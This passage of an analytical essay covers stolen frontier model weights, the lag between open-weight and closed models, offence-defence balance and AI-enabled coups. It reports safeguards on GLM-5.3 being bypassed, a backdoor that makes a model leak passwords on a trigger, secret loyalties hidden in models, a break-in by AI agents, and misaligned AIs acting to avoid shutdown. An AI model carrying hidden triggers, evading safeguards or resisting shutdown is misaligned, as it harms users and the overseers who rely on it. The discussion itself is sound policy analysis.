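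Of these measures, requiring regular permission would probably constrain a thief most, because a smuggled chip would soon become useless. Restricting connections between chips is better suited to preventing large training clusters, since a thief needs to connect only 16 chips to run one copy. Hendrycks and colleagues also think satellites could easily find undeclared data centres. That is plausible for the enormous sites that train frontier models, but 1,600 chips would fit in an ordinary warehouse. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that their measures would reduce the number of working smuggled chips, but not to zero.

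Export controls would not stop a state from using chips it already owns, or a criminal from renting chips in a country with a plentiful supply. Scarcity might make renting more expensive, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for AI models' output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. But a shortage also raises costs for defenders.

### Cloud providers, courts and sanctions

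A group that rents chips must use a cloud provider, which knows who is paying and how much computing they use. The provider can refuse anonymous customers and watch for suspicious ones after a theft. Recognising the stolen model is harder, because a new customer who rents 16 chips for a language model would not stand out. Many ordinary companies now run large open-weight models, and the European bank Revolut has moved 2,000 engineers to Chinese ones, according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*.

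Confidential computing could make stolen models even harder to detect, because it hides a developer's weights from data centre staff and would hide a thief's copy in the same way. Providers are therefore more likely to catch a group that suddenly rents thousands of chips than one that runs a few copies.

Criminal prosecution is usually too slow to end the misuse of a stolen model during the early period. Linwei Ding, who stole trade secrets from Google, was convicted 22 months after his arrest. An arrest could stop a thief sooner, but only if investigators identified the thief and found every copy. The threat of prison is more useful before a theft, when an employee is deciding whether to take a bribe, but it has little effect on an intelligence officer who never leaves their own country.

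Sanctions can reach a foreign company that prosecutors cannot. If a company ran a stolen model, sanctions could cut it off from customers, suppliers and banks. Governments would first need good evidence that the company had the model, which would be hard to get if the company used it only internally. A terrorist group has no legitimate business to protect, so sanctions would threaten it much less.

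These risks force a thief to work quietly. A group in hiding cannot openly sell access to the model, recruit specialists or raise money from investors. This seriously limits a criminal business that wants to grow, but not a group planning one attack.

### How a stolen model ages

A stolen model keeps all its abilities but becomes less valuable as newer models appear. Suppose someone had stolen Claude Opus 4.6 when Anthropic released it on 5 February 2026. Two months later, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had ever measured. On 16 June, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which CAISI judged about as good as Opus 4.6 at cyber tasks. The thief's advantage over people who download models would have lasted a little over four months. It might have lasted longer for complex attacks, since GLM-5.2 matched only the older Opus 4.5 on AISI's simulated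 networks.

How much less dangerous a stolen model becomes with age depends on the type of harm. A model that finds flaws in software becomes less dangerous as people repair the flaws it can find. Instructions for making a dangerous virus would work just as well a year later, unless vaccines or controls on materials had improved. Developing a newer model does not by itself reduce what a thief can do with the stolen one.

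A thief could also use the stolen model to help build a better one. A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Let *L* be the number of months by which the best open-weight models trail the frontier, and let *r* be the thief's speed of progress as a fraction of the frontier's. After *t* months, the thief's best model is as good as the frontier was at month *rt*, and the best open-weight model is as good as the frontier was at month *t* − *L*. The thief stays ahead of what anyone can download until the two are equal, which happens when:

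*t* = *L* ÷ (1 − *r*)

If the lag is four months and the thief makes no progress, the advantage lasts four months. If the thief progresses half as fast as the leading developers, the advantage lasts eight months, and at three-quarters of their speed it lasts 16. A thief who progressed as fast as they did would keep the advantage indefinitely.

A small group would probably make little progress in AI research, which takes huge amounts of computing. In 2024, OpenAI used most of its research computing for experiments and other work besides the final training runs. A group with 1,600 chips could not experiment on anything like that scale. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of more than 95 percent between the computing used to train a model and its performance on standard tests, but that figure describes models that companies trained themselves. A thief starts with a finished model and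 can train it further, which takes much less computing than starting again.

A state with tens of thousands of chips and an experienced AI laboratory is more worrying. Amodei thinks distillation can bring Chinese companies to within a few months of the American frontier but not past it. Stolen weights would give the laboratory a better starting point than distillation, and the stolen model could do some of the research. The laboratory would still need good training methods, which do not come with the weights. It might need to steal those too, or a newer model every few months.

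### How long the early period lasts

The lag between closed and open-weight models is the best available guide to how long a stolen model offers something people cannot download. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models since January had trailed closed models by an average of four months on its index of general ability. The gap in scores was about the same as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In July, AISI put the lag in cyber skills at four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. CAISI (2026) found a longer lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model.

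| Assessment | Open-weight model | Skills tested | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best at each time since January | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Separate cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |
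| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

The estimates differ partly because the organisations use different tests. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, points out that the choice of tests has a large effect on CAISI's results. It also criticises CAISI and Epoch AI for running models in simple standard setups instead of with the more elaborate software the models learned to use in training. AISI warns that its figures apply only to cyber skills, so they are of little use for estimating how soon an open-weight model might help someone make a biological weapon.

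The same model can look close to the frontier on one test and far behind on another. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12 percent of attempts, compared with 14 percent for Mythos, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. The security company Irregular found a much larger gap. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 attack scenarios, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical assessment.

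Anthropic's result is a reason not to rely on a long early period. In July 2026, SC Media reported that Anthropic expected many other companies to develop models like Mythos within six to 12 months, and Dennison said no open-weight model was close to Mythos at turning flaws into working attacks. Joint British and American tests that month supported his view. Kimi K3 never gained full control of its target in 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so in 20 on average. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 a few weeks later. The tests are too different to show that the gap had closed, but they show how quickly a confident judgement about open-weight models can become outdated.

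The early period for a capability is somewhat longer than the measured lag, because the lag is usually counted from the closed model's release. Anthropic had Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before announcing it. If other developers do the same, a lag of four to seven months means an early period of roughly five and a half to eight and a half months. A thief who breaks in during the weeks before the announcement gains the most.

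### Why protect a model that others will soon match

Spending billions of dollars to protect a model may seem wasteful if a criminal can download something equivalent within a year. This objection is partly right, because strong security at one company cannot keep a capability out of circulation if other companies publish it.

Victims are least prepared in the first months after a new model appears. AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to act before others get similar abilities without the safeguards. Preventing a theft only postpones the harm unless defenders use that time, so that an attacker who has to wait for an open-weight model faces better-protected targets.

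The lag also restarts with each new frontier model. A developer that protects its weights well always keeps the latest few months of progress from thieves. If it failed repeatedly, a capable thief would always have that progress, and defenders would never have time to prepare before an attacker had the same model.

A developer can also take precautions before it publishes a model's weights, whereas a theft gives it no such chance. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, to test and strengthen its safeguards. The safeguards seem to have achieved little, since Anthropic could bypass them with fairly simple techniques and the model refused none of Irregular's offensive tasks. A longer delay would at least have given defenders more time.

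### The dispute over open weights

Whether developers should publish powerful models at all became a major dispute in July 2026, after reports that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights. By 2 August, 235 companies had signed it, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI signed after the letter came out, although they sell mostly closed models, and that Anthropic did not.

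The signatories acknowledge that a developer cannot control weights after publishing them. But they argue that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that open weights let many more people look for flaws and develop safeguards. They also think relying on a few closed models is risky, because a break-in or failure at one company could affect everyone who depends on it.

The best example in favour of open-weight models is Hugging Face, which turned to them when leading closed models refused to help it investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents. A special access programme for trusted defenders might have solved the problem, but a company under attack may not have time to apply. It may also not want to send evidence of a break-in to another AI company, especially a break-in carried out by an AI company's agents. With an open-weight model, it can keep everything on its own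 computers.

Open-weight models also help find flaws before anyone exploits them. Metz reports in *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI* that the security company Tenzai used Z.ai's models to win a three-month contest to find weaknesses in the networks of banks, airlines, government agencies and other organisations. Low prices let small organisations check their software more often. In Semgrep's tests, GLM-5.2 found one common type of flaw for about 17 cents per flaw, roughly an eighth of what leading closed models cost. However, an attacker can use the same cheap model to search for the same flaws.

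Amodei replied to the letter a few days later, saying that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open-weight models and regarded harmless ones as a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would not prevent cyberattacks or biological attacks, because legitimate businesses are unlikely to carry them out. But he disputed the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He is particularly worried about biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer.

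Both sides have commercial interests. Anthropic sells access to closed models, which compete with cheap open-weight ones. Many of the signatories sell chips, cloud computing or software, which customers want more when good models are free.

One weakness in the signatories' comparison with open-source software is that users have good reason to install a version that repairs a flaw, while someone who wants to misuse a model has no reason to install better safeguards. That person can keep the old copy or remove the safeguards from the new one. Microsoft and Nvidia, which both signed the letter, accept part of this problem in a later joint paper. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* quotes them as saying that a provider's safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable" once others hold the weights. Defenders can also download a copy that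 someone has tampered with. Researchers at the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a "backdoor" in a small Alibaba model that made it leak a project's passwords in response to a particular trigger.

The case for open weights is stronger for cybersecurity than for biology. A company can use an open-weight model to repair its own software, and each repair makes the model less useful to attackers. Open-weight models give hospitals and the public no similar way to protect themselves from a new virus.

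Amodei wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release. The letter also supports rigorous testing, though it opposes "premature restrictions" on open models. Tests could show which models are safe to publish immediately and which should wait until defenders have had time to prepare. But the tests would have to cover every country with a leading developer, as Amodei acknowledges, because a dangerous model that one company publishes is available everywhere. He thinks China might agree to limited cooperation on biological weapons, since a pandemic would threaten China too.

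## When being outnumbered is enough, and when it is not

Suppose a criminal group steals a frontier model and runs 100 copies of it to defraud online shoppers. Banks run thousands of copies of equally good models to catch fraud. The group will steal some money, but the banks will work out how, block the method and carry on. Now suppose another group uses its 100 copies to design a virus that spreads easily and kills many of the people it infects. This group needs to succeed only once, because no number of safe AI systems can undo the virus's release.

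The fraud is a contest of resources, which the larger side usually wins. With the virus, the attackers need to succeed only once, so outnumbering them protects the victims much less. Karnofsky's last two premises are that the well-run majority will use its lead for defence and that a small minority cannot then cause irrecoverable harm. Both are therefore much easier to accept for attacks like the fraud than for attacks like the virus.

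### Copying the other side's strategy

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gives a reason to expect the larger side to keep its advantage. The assumption is that for any strategy an AI with unintended goals could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has an analogous strategy that would gain them a similar amount of "flexible influence". Influence is flexible if its owners can decide later what to do with it, as they can with money or computing power.

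The name comes from game theory. In noughts and crosses, the second player cannot have a strategy that always wins. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move, then follow that strategy as if they were the second player. This works because both players have the same moves available and an extra move is never a disadvantage.

Christiano's version is similar. Suppose people with safe AI control 99 percent of the world's resources and a dangerous AI controls 1 percent. The people could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI, and copy whatever it does, such as starting profitable companies. Each group should do as well as the AI on average, so together they should end up with about 99 percent of the influence. They could do even better by cooperating to shut the AI down.

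Christiano meant this as an assumption for the sake of argument, and he listed 11 ways it could fail. The most basic is that alignment may be difficult. If safe AI is less capable than dangerous AI, the majority cannot copy strategies that depend on better thinking. A dangerous AI could also threaten to kill people, who might have no equally good threat to make in return because the AI is less fragile. In the comments on his post, Christiano added that people might hand their resources to an unsafe AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. Wei Dai, another commenter, objected that people may be unable to understand a complex strategy well enough to copy it.

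Some of these exceptions matter less when the danger comes from human thieves. A thief has the same model as the developer, or an older one, so the thief's AI is no smarter than everyone else's. Thieves are also as vulnerable as their victims, so a government that released a contagious virus would endanger its own population.

But law-abiding organisations cannot copy a strategy of extortion or sabotage. A bank that loses money to hackers can't make up the loss by hacking someone else. More importantly, the assumption is about gaining influence, so it is somewhat reassuring if a thief wants a larger share of money, customers or territory. It is hardly reassuring if the thief wants to destroy things, because the majority would gain nothing by copying that.

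When an attacker wants money, a well-funded defender may be able to make them give up. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) models an attacker who compares costs with expected gains. As the defender spends more, the attacker at first spends more too. Beyond a certain point the extra effort no longer pays, so the attacker cuts back, then stops completely when the defender's spending reaches the "Price of Deterrence". The model fits a ransom gang facing a large bank reasonably well, although the gang may then move on to a hospital with weaker defences. It does not apply well to a group that wants to kill people and does not expect to profit.

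### Repeated attempts

When a single success would be a catastrophe, safety depends on every attempt failing. Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds and *k* the number of attempts. Each attempt fails with a chance of 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, they all fail with a chance of (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

| Chance of success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
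|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | More than 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

If a defence stops 999 out of 1,000 attempts on average, 100 attempts have a 9.5 percent chance of producing at least one success, and 1,000 attempts have a 63 percent chance.

Halving *p* has almost the same effect as halving *k*. Either would reduce the 9.5 percent to about 4.9 percent, and the 63 percent to about 39 percent. When the total risk is small, it is roughly *p* times *k*, so halving either one roughly halves it. Halving achieves much less when there are so many attempts that at least one is almost certain to succeed. With 5,000 attempts, each with a 0.1 percent chance of success, the risk is 99.3 percent, and halving the number of attempts reduces it only to about 92 percent. Keeping a model away from half of the people who would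 misuse it is therefore most useful while there are still few of them.

The number of safe AI systems does not appear in the formula, so adding more helps only if they reduce *k*, for example by finding groups that are planning an attack, or reduce *p*, for example by improving vaccines. Protecting weights also reduces *k*, but not always in proportion, because *k* is the number of attempts, not groups. One group with a stolen model could easily make hundreds of attempts to break into a computer network, but far fewer to produce a virus, since each would take materials, laboratory work and time.

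The assumption of independence is doubtful. Copies of the same model may come up with the same plan, which then fails for the same reason each time. Suppose nobody knows whether a certain attack is possible. There is a 10 percent chance that it works once in every 100 attempts on average, and a 90 percent chance that it never works. The average chance of success per attempt is still 0.1 percent. But the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is only about 10 percent, compared with 63 percent if the attempts were independent.

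Attempts can also affect one another. If attackers learn from earlier failures, *p* rises, and a group that finds a working method may publish it. Defenders learn from failed attacks too, and can often repair the flaw an attacker tried to use. The formula is therefore better for comparing precautions than for predicting a catastrophe.

### The disagreement between Byrnes and Karnofsky

Steve Byrnes thinks a few dangerous AI systems could defeat many safe ones, because they could do things that safe systems would not. He introduces his concerns in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 1. What’s the problem* (2022), the first post in a series about hypothetical AI that works like a brain. In a comment on the post, a reader named Max Ra quoted a passage that lists several of these advantages. Dangerous systems could steal resources, manipulate people and institutions with lies, and cause wars, pandemics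 and blackouts. They would also not have to coordinate many people with different aims.

The last advantage may be the most important one for human thieves. Suppose a safe AI finds signs that someone in another country is growing a dangerous virus. That person can act without convincing anyone, but the AI's operators have to convince their own government, which has to convince the other government, which may need a court order before the police can search the building.

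Karnofsky thinks Byrnes assumes that there are fairly simple ways to cause mass destruction, and that the world could stop them only with draconian measures. He does not think this should be the default expectation, because there is little historical evidence for it. The few capable people who wanted widespread destruction have failed, and the individuals who have done the most damage did so by building a following, and above all by taking control of a government. He also has not found any specific plan for unstoppable destruction convincing.

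He also suspects that aligning an AI may take fewer resources than Byrnes assumes, which would make safe systems more common. He thinks Byrnes's concerns are good but not decisive.

Karnofsky argues that misaligned AIs are less likely to do damage if they will probably fail in the end. The online essay *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* gives several reasons an AI might act anyway. If it expects its developer to shut it down, it may prefer a small chance of success to certain defeat. It may overestimate its chances, or it may want something much less ambitious than control of the world. The essay quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who points out that a model due for replacement within months may have to act as soon as it has any chance. Thieves have a similar reason to hurry, because within months a stolen model loses its advantage over models anyone can download.

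The historical evidence is also weaker than it first appears. Suppose 30 capable groups (an invented number) have tried to cause an irrecoverable catastrophe and all have failed. That would be evidence against a 50 percent chance of success per attempt. But if the chance were 9.5 percent, 30 failures in a row would still happen about one time in 20. The record can therefore rule out a high chance of success per attempt, but not a lower chance that would be intolerable if there were many more attempts.

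AI could well lead to more attempts. Suppose one in a million of the world's five billion adults wants to cause mass death, which would be 5,000 people. If each has a one in 10,000 chance of having the necessary skill, there is about a 39 percent chance that at least one of them has it. If a stolen model raises each person's chance to one in 100, about 50 of them would have it. These numbers are invented too, but they show how quickly the number of capable attackers could grow if the skill became easier to acquire.

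Karnofsky's strongest point is that few people want mass destruction, which is a point about *k*. It is reassuring only as long as most of those people can't get the model, so it supports strict protection of the weights as much as it supports optimism about the majority.

### What happens when both sides spend more

If everyone has better AI, attackers and defenders will both be more effective. In 2019, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe studied how the offence-defence balance changes when both sides invest more. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) summarises their main result for cybersecurity. An increase in investment on both sides tends to help the attacker when total investment is low and the defender when it is high.

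A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender both search for them. Each side finds any particular flaw with a chance of *x*, independently of the other, and the defender repairs every flaw it finds before the attack. On average, the attacker is left with this number of usable flaws:

100 × *x* × (1 − *x*)

| Share of flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use, on average |
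|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 1 |

As both sides get better at searching, the program first becomes less secure and then more secure. The early stage could be dangerous even if defenders are certain to win eventually. An attacker may need only one flaw. If both sides find 99 percent of the flaws, there is about a 63 percent chance that at least one usable flaw remains. If they both find 99.9 percent, the chance falls to about 9.5 percent.

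The result also depends on the defender making the effort. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* points out that the attacker gains if it invests and the defender does not. The paper expects the leading technology companies to invest, and some have already begun to, but its concern is organisations that are slower to adopt new technology. In the example above, a defender that repaired nothing would leave the attacker with 10 usable flaws at the lowest level of skill and 99 at the highest, so more capable AI would make the defender's position steadily worse.

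*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) reports that Garfinkel and Dafoe looked at a number of military scenarios and found that the results varied widely, with missiles, for instance, probably favouring the attacker. We therefore can't assume that every technology eventually favours defenders once both sides have enough of it.

A recent model suggests that a defender's advantage can shrink as the defender invests. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) uses an "arms race ratio", which compares the effect of a little more AI on each side:

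*R* = (∂*q*/∂*a*) ÷ (−∂*q*/∂*d*)

Here *q* is the level of insecurity, *a* is the attacker's investment in AI and *d* is the defender's. The top of the fraction is how much insecurity rises if the attacker invests slightly more, and the bottom is how much it falls if the defender does. If *R* is below 1, an extra unit of defence lowers insecurity by more than an extra unit of attack raises it. In the model, the attacker's AI can make attacks more powerful and erode the defender's AI. The erosion matters more when the defender has more AI. *R* may therefore start below 1 and rise as the defender invests more.

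This means that an early advantage for defenders may not last, especially if they rely heavily on AI that an attacker can deceive or disable. Defenders could reduce that weakness with people who can check the AI's work and defences that work without it. It does not follow that defenders should spend less, because *R* compares only the next unit of investment on each side. *The Adversarial Discount* notes that the final outcome also depends on costs and on how each side responds to the other.

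*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) questions how useful it is to ask which side the balance favours. People use the term to mean the risk of war, relative spending, the amount of damage or the difficulty of an attack, and the answer can depend on which they mean. The paper argues that the aim should be to help defenders, whichever side has the advantage. That is good advice for someone designing defences, but a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights, or how much to spend on guarding them, still has to judge whether a particular capability would help attackers more than defenders.

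### Software flaws and engineered viruses

That judgement comes out differently for cyberattacks and for engineered viruses, mainly because defenders can repair software before anyone attacks it.

| | Cyberattack | Engineered virus |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the weakness first | A good model can search the same program that an attacker would | Defenders may not know which virus to prepare for |
| Making a remedy | Often takes hours or days for one flaw | A vaccine takes months of development, testing and manufacturing |
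| Distributing it | Copies cost almost nothing, but owners have to install them | Staff have to make and deliver billions of doses |
| If the remedy arrives late | Owners can disconnect machines and restore files from backups | The virus has already spread, and the dead cannot be brought back |

The Covid-19 pandemic shows how long defenders need even when they work unusually fast. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus in January 2020, and regulators in Britain and the United States authorised the first vaccines that December. If infections doubled every five days, 100 infections would become about 400,000 in 60 days and 100 million in 100 days. A real outbreak would slow as people stayed at home or became immune, but even a vaccine that took only three months would arrive too late for much of the first wave.

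Better AI would probably speed up vaccine design, but researchers would still have to test the vaccine on people, and factories would still have to make it. Having the better model also doesn't guarantee a cure. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* gives the example of a very capable AI for predicting protein structure, which might not easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a weaker one. The paper also notes that the majority's lead could disappear if progress in a field approaches a ceiling. Defenders and attackers would then have about equally good models, and safety would depend on whether the technology favours defence or attack.

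Some biological defences work even when nobody knows the virus in advance. Governments can stockpile good masks, improve the air in public buildings, and look for unfamiliar viruses in sewage. These measures would reduce the harm from almost any airborne outbreak, and AI could make some of them cheaper. But they depend on construction and public spending, which do not speed up just because more copies of a safe model are running.

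Defenders do have one advantage in biology, because an attacker has to obtain materials and grow the virus, and may fail at this even with good instructions. A cyberattack needs no such physical step, so a single biological attempt is probably less likely to succeed than a break-in. But a successful one would be much harder to contain.

Cyber defence is also harder than the comparison may suggest. A repair can show attackers where the flaw was, and GLM-5.3 built its attacks on Firefox from repairs that had not yet reached users. Some hospitals and factories also run equipment that they cannot update without stopping work. An attack that shut off electricity across a large region for weeks could kill many people before engineers restored power. The case that the majority has an advantage is strongest for well-maintained commercial software, and weaker for the old systems that run power stations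 and water supplies.

### A known defence that takes years to install

When the NSA warned about encryption in December 2026, defenders already had a remedy for the threat. Much of today's encryption relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a reasonable time. Researchers have known for decades that a large quantum computer could solve some of them, so they designed "post-quantum" encryption, which relies on problems that should be hard for quantum computers too. The US standards agency published its first finished standards for it in August 2024.

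On 2 December 2026, US officials said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some encryption now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA told those who run the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" the switch to quantum-resistant methods. In guidance aimed mainly at those networks and their contractors, the agency asked them to find and remove several kinds of encryption not approved for government use, some of which are also common on ordinary websites.

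More than two years after the standards appeared, even some of the most security-conscious organisations in the United States had not finished installing them. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* explains that the upgrades involve hardware as well as software and are not always easy, cheap or quick. The NSA advised agencies to isolate and monitor any system they could not fix immediately.

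The new encryption comes too late for some information, because spies already have encrypted copies that they hope to read one day. Under a test named after the mathematician Michele Mosca, data is at risk if the time it must stay secret, plus the time it takes to switch to new encryption, is longer than the time until someone can break the old encryption. If a medical record must stay private for 20 years and the hospital needs five years to switch, the old encryption has to last 25 years. An AI discovery that made it breakable after only ten years would expose the record, and no later upgrade could protect the copies spies already have.

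Post-quantum encryption may have weaknesses of its own. CBS News reports that Anthropic said it had found a method that quantum computers could use against it. A group that assesses such research said the threats remained largely hypothetical. Organisations may still have to replace their encryption more than once, and those that can do so quickly will be safer than those that treat the current switch as final.

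The episode somewhat supports the premise that the majority will use its lead for defence. The companies told the government about their discoveries, and Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, said they were working to help organisations make the change. The government also said there was no immediate and widespread threat, so defenders seem to have had some warning. The outcome could have been much worse if a hostile intelligence agency had made the discoveries first or stolen them from one of the companies.

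But defenders had an unusually good start. They had known about the general danger for decades, experts had already designed a replacement, and governments had a strong interest in adopting it. Defenders might have none of these advantages when a new capability appears. An early period of six months would then be enough to warn people, and perhaps to protect the most important systems, but probably not to replace equipment throughout the economy.

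### If defence cannot keep up

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers what would happen if a technology made mass destruction easy and there were no good defence against it. He compares inventions to balls drawn from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (a mixture of good and bad). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one so far, but it has no way to uninvent a technology.

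Bostrom's best-known example is "easy nukes". Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large facilities, so few groups can build them. Bostrom asks what would have happened if physicists had discovered a way to set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Even if almost everyone had behaved responsibly, a few people would have used the method, and cities would probably not have survived.

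Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, governments cannot reliably prevent small groups from committing very serious crimes, countries cannot reliably solve global problems together, and people's motives vary so widely that at least some would choose destruction. He does not claim to know that the hypothesis is true.

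A stolen frontier model could help someone find or use a black ball, though it would not be one itself. In the repeated-attempts formula, easy nukes have a high *p* and a large *k*, so a safe majority would hardly matter. The hypothesis does not imply that every dangerous capability is like this, but it is a reason not to assume that none will be, just because the world has survived all its inventions so far.

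Bostrom discusses four responses: slowing the development of dangerous technologies, reducing the number of people with destructive motives, policing that can stop almost anyone before they act, and global governance strong enough to make countries cooperate. He thinks the first two could help but would rarely be enough. The other two are troubling because a government that could watch everyone closely enough to prevent every attack could also prevent every protest. Bostrom acknowledges this danger, and his argument is most useful as a description of the choice the world would face if early protection and ordinary defence both failed.

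### When the few are the danger

Keeping powerful AI in a few hands creates a smaller version of the same problem. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that the people who control the best models could use them to seize power, even in an established democracy. Their report focuses mainly on leaders of AI companies, heads of government and military officials, all of whom could legitimately hold a model that is perfectly protected from theft.

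A would-be dictator needs soldiers, police and officials to seize a country, and coups can fail because too many of these people refuse to take part. If AI systems could fight, watch the population and run government departments, a leader would need far fewer human supporters, and citizens would lose the protection that such refusals have long given them.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways this could happen. A leader could openly replace people with AI systems loyal to the leader rather than the law. Someone at an AI company could secretly train a model to serve them, so that it behaved normally until they needed it. Or a small group could have sole access to AI that was much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking, persuasion or designing weapons.

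Secret loyalties would be particularly hard to deal with, because other organisations might unknowingly install the same disloyal model in many places, and the model might help train its successors. Measures against theft do not necessarily prevent secret loyalties, since a company can stop anyone from copying the weights and still allow an executive to alter them. Rules that require several people to approve a change would help with both problems, but only if the executive cannot overrule or replace those people.

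Staged release illustrates the conflict between preventing theft and preventing a coup. It reduces the number of people who could misuse the model, but gives the selected users an advantage over everyone else while it lasts. Six months might be long enough for software companies to repair important flaws, but also for a leader with exclusive access to gain an advantage that later releases would not undo.

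Whether having more holders is safer depends on the type of danger. Suppose, again using invented numbers, that each holder of a model has a 1 percent chance of trying to seize power. With a single holder and no rivals, an attempt might succeed 80 percent of the time, for a total risk of 0.8 percent. With ten holders, the chance that somebody tries rises to almost 10 percent. But if the other nine usually stop the attempt, so that it succeeds only 5 percent of the time, the total risk falls to about 0.5 percent.

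Increasing the number of holders makes a catastrophic virus more likely. If each holder has a 1 percent chance of trying to release one, and half of all attempts succeed whatever the others do, the risk is 0.5 percent with one holder and about 4.9 percent with ten. Dividing power among rivals makes sense against a coup because they can resist it, but a single successful release of a virus is enough for catastrophe, so it is better for fewer people to be able to make one.

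Keeping few copies of the weights but allowing many users can reduce both risks. A model can be stored in a few well-guarded places while legislators, courts, rival companies and independent researchers use it through accounts with suitable safeguards. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar similarly recommend that developers share powerful capabilities with several independent groups. This would make it harder for one leader to gain a decisive advantage, and would not give every group the means to remove the model's safeguards.

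They propose several other checks. Developers should have clear rules that their models will not help with a coup, even when the customer is a government. Independent auditors should look for secret loyalties, and developers should tell outsiders what their most capable models can do and what they use them for. Governments should require military AI to obey the law, and buy it from more than one supplier so that a single company cannot control it all. Governments should also avoid merging the leading AI projects into one unless this is really necessary.

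These checks are harder to apply to the people who most need checking. A head of government may be able to dismiss an inspector, though one who reports to several authorities is harder to silence. A company could give its auditors a different version of the model from the one it uses, but this is harder to do when auditors can inspect the running model. Nobody can yet reliably find a loyalty that a skilled developer has hidden in a model, so it is safer to make secret changes hard to introduce than to rely on finding them afterwards.
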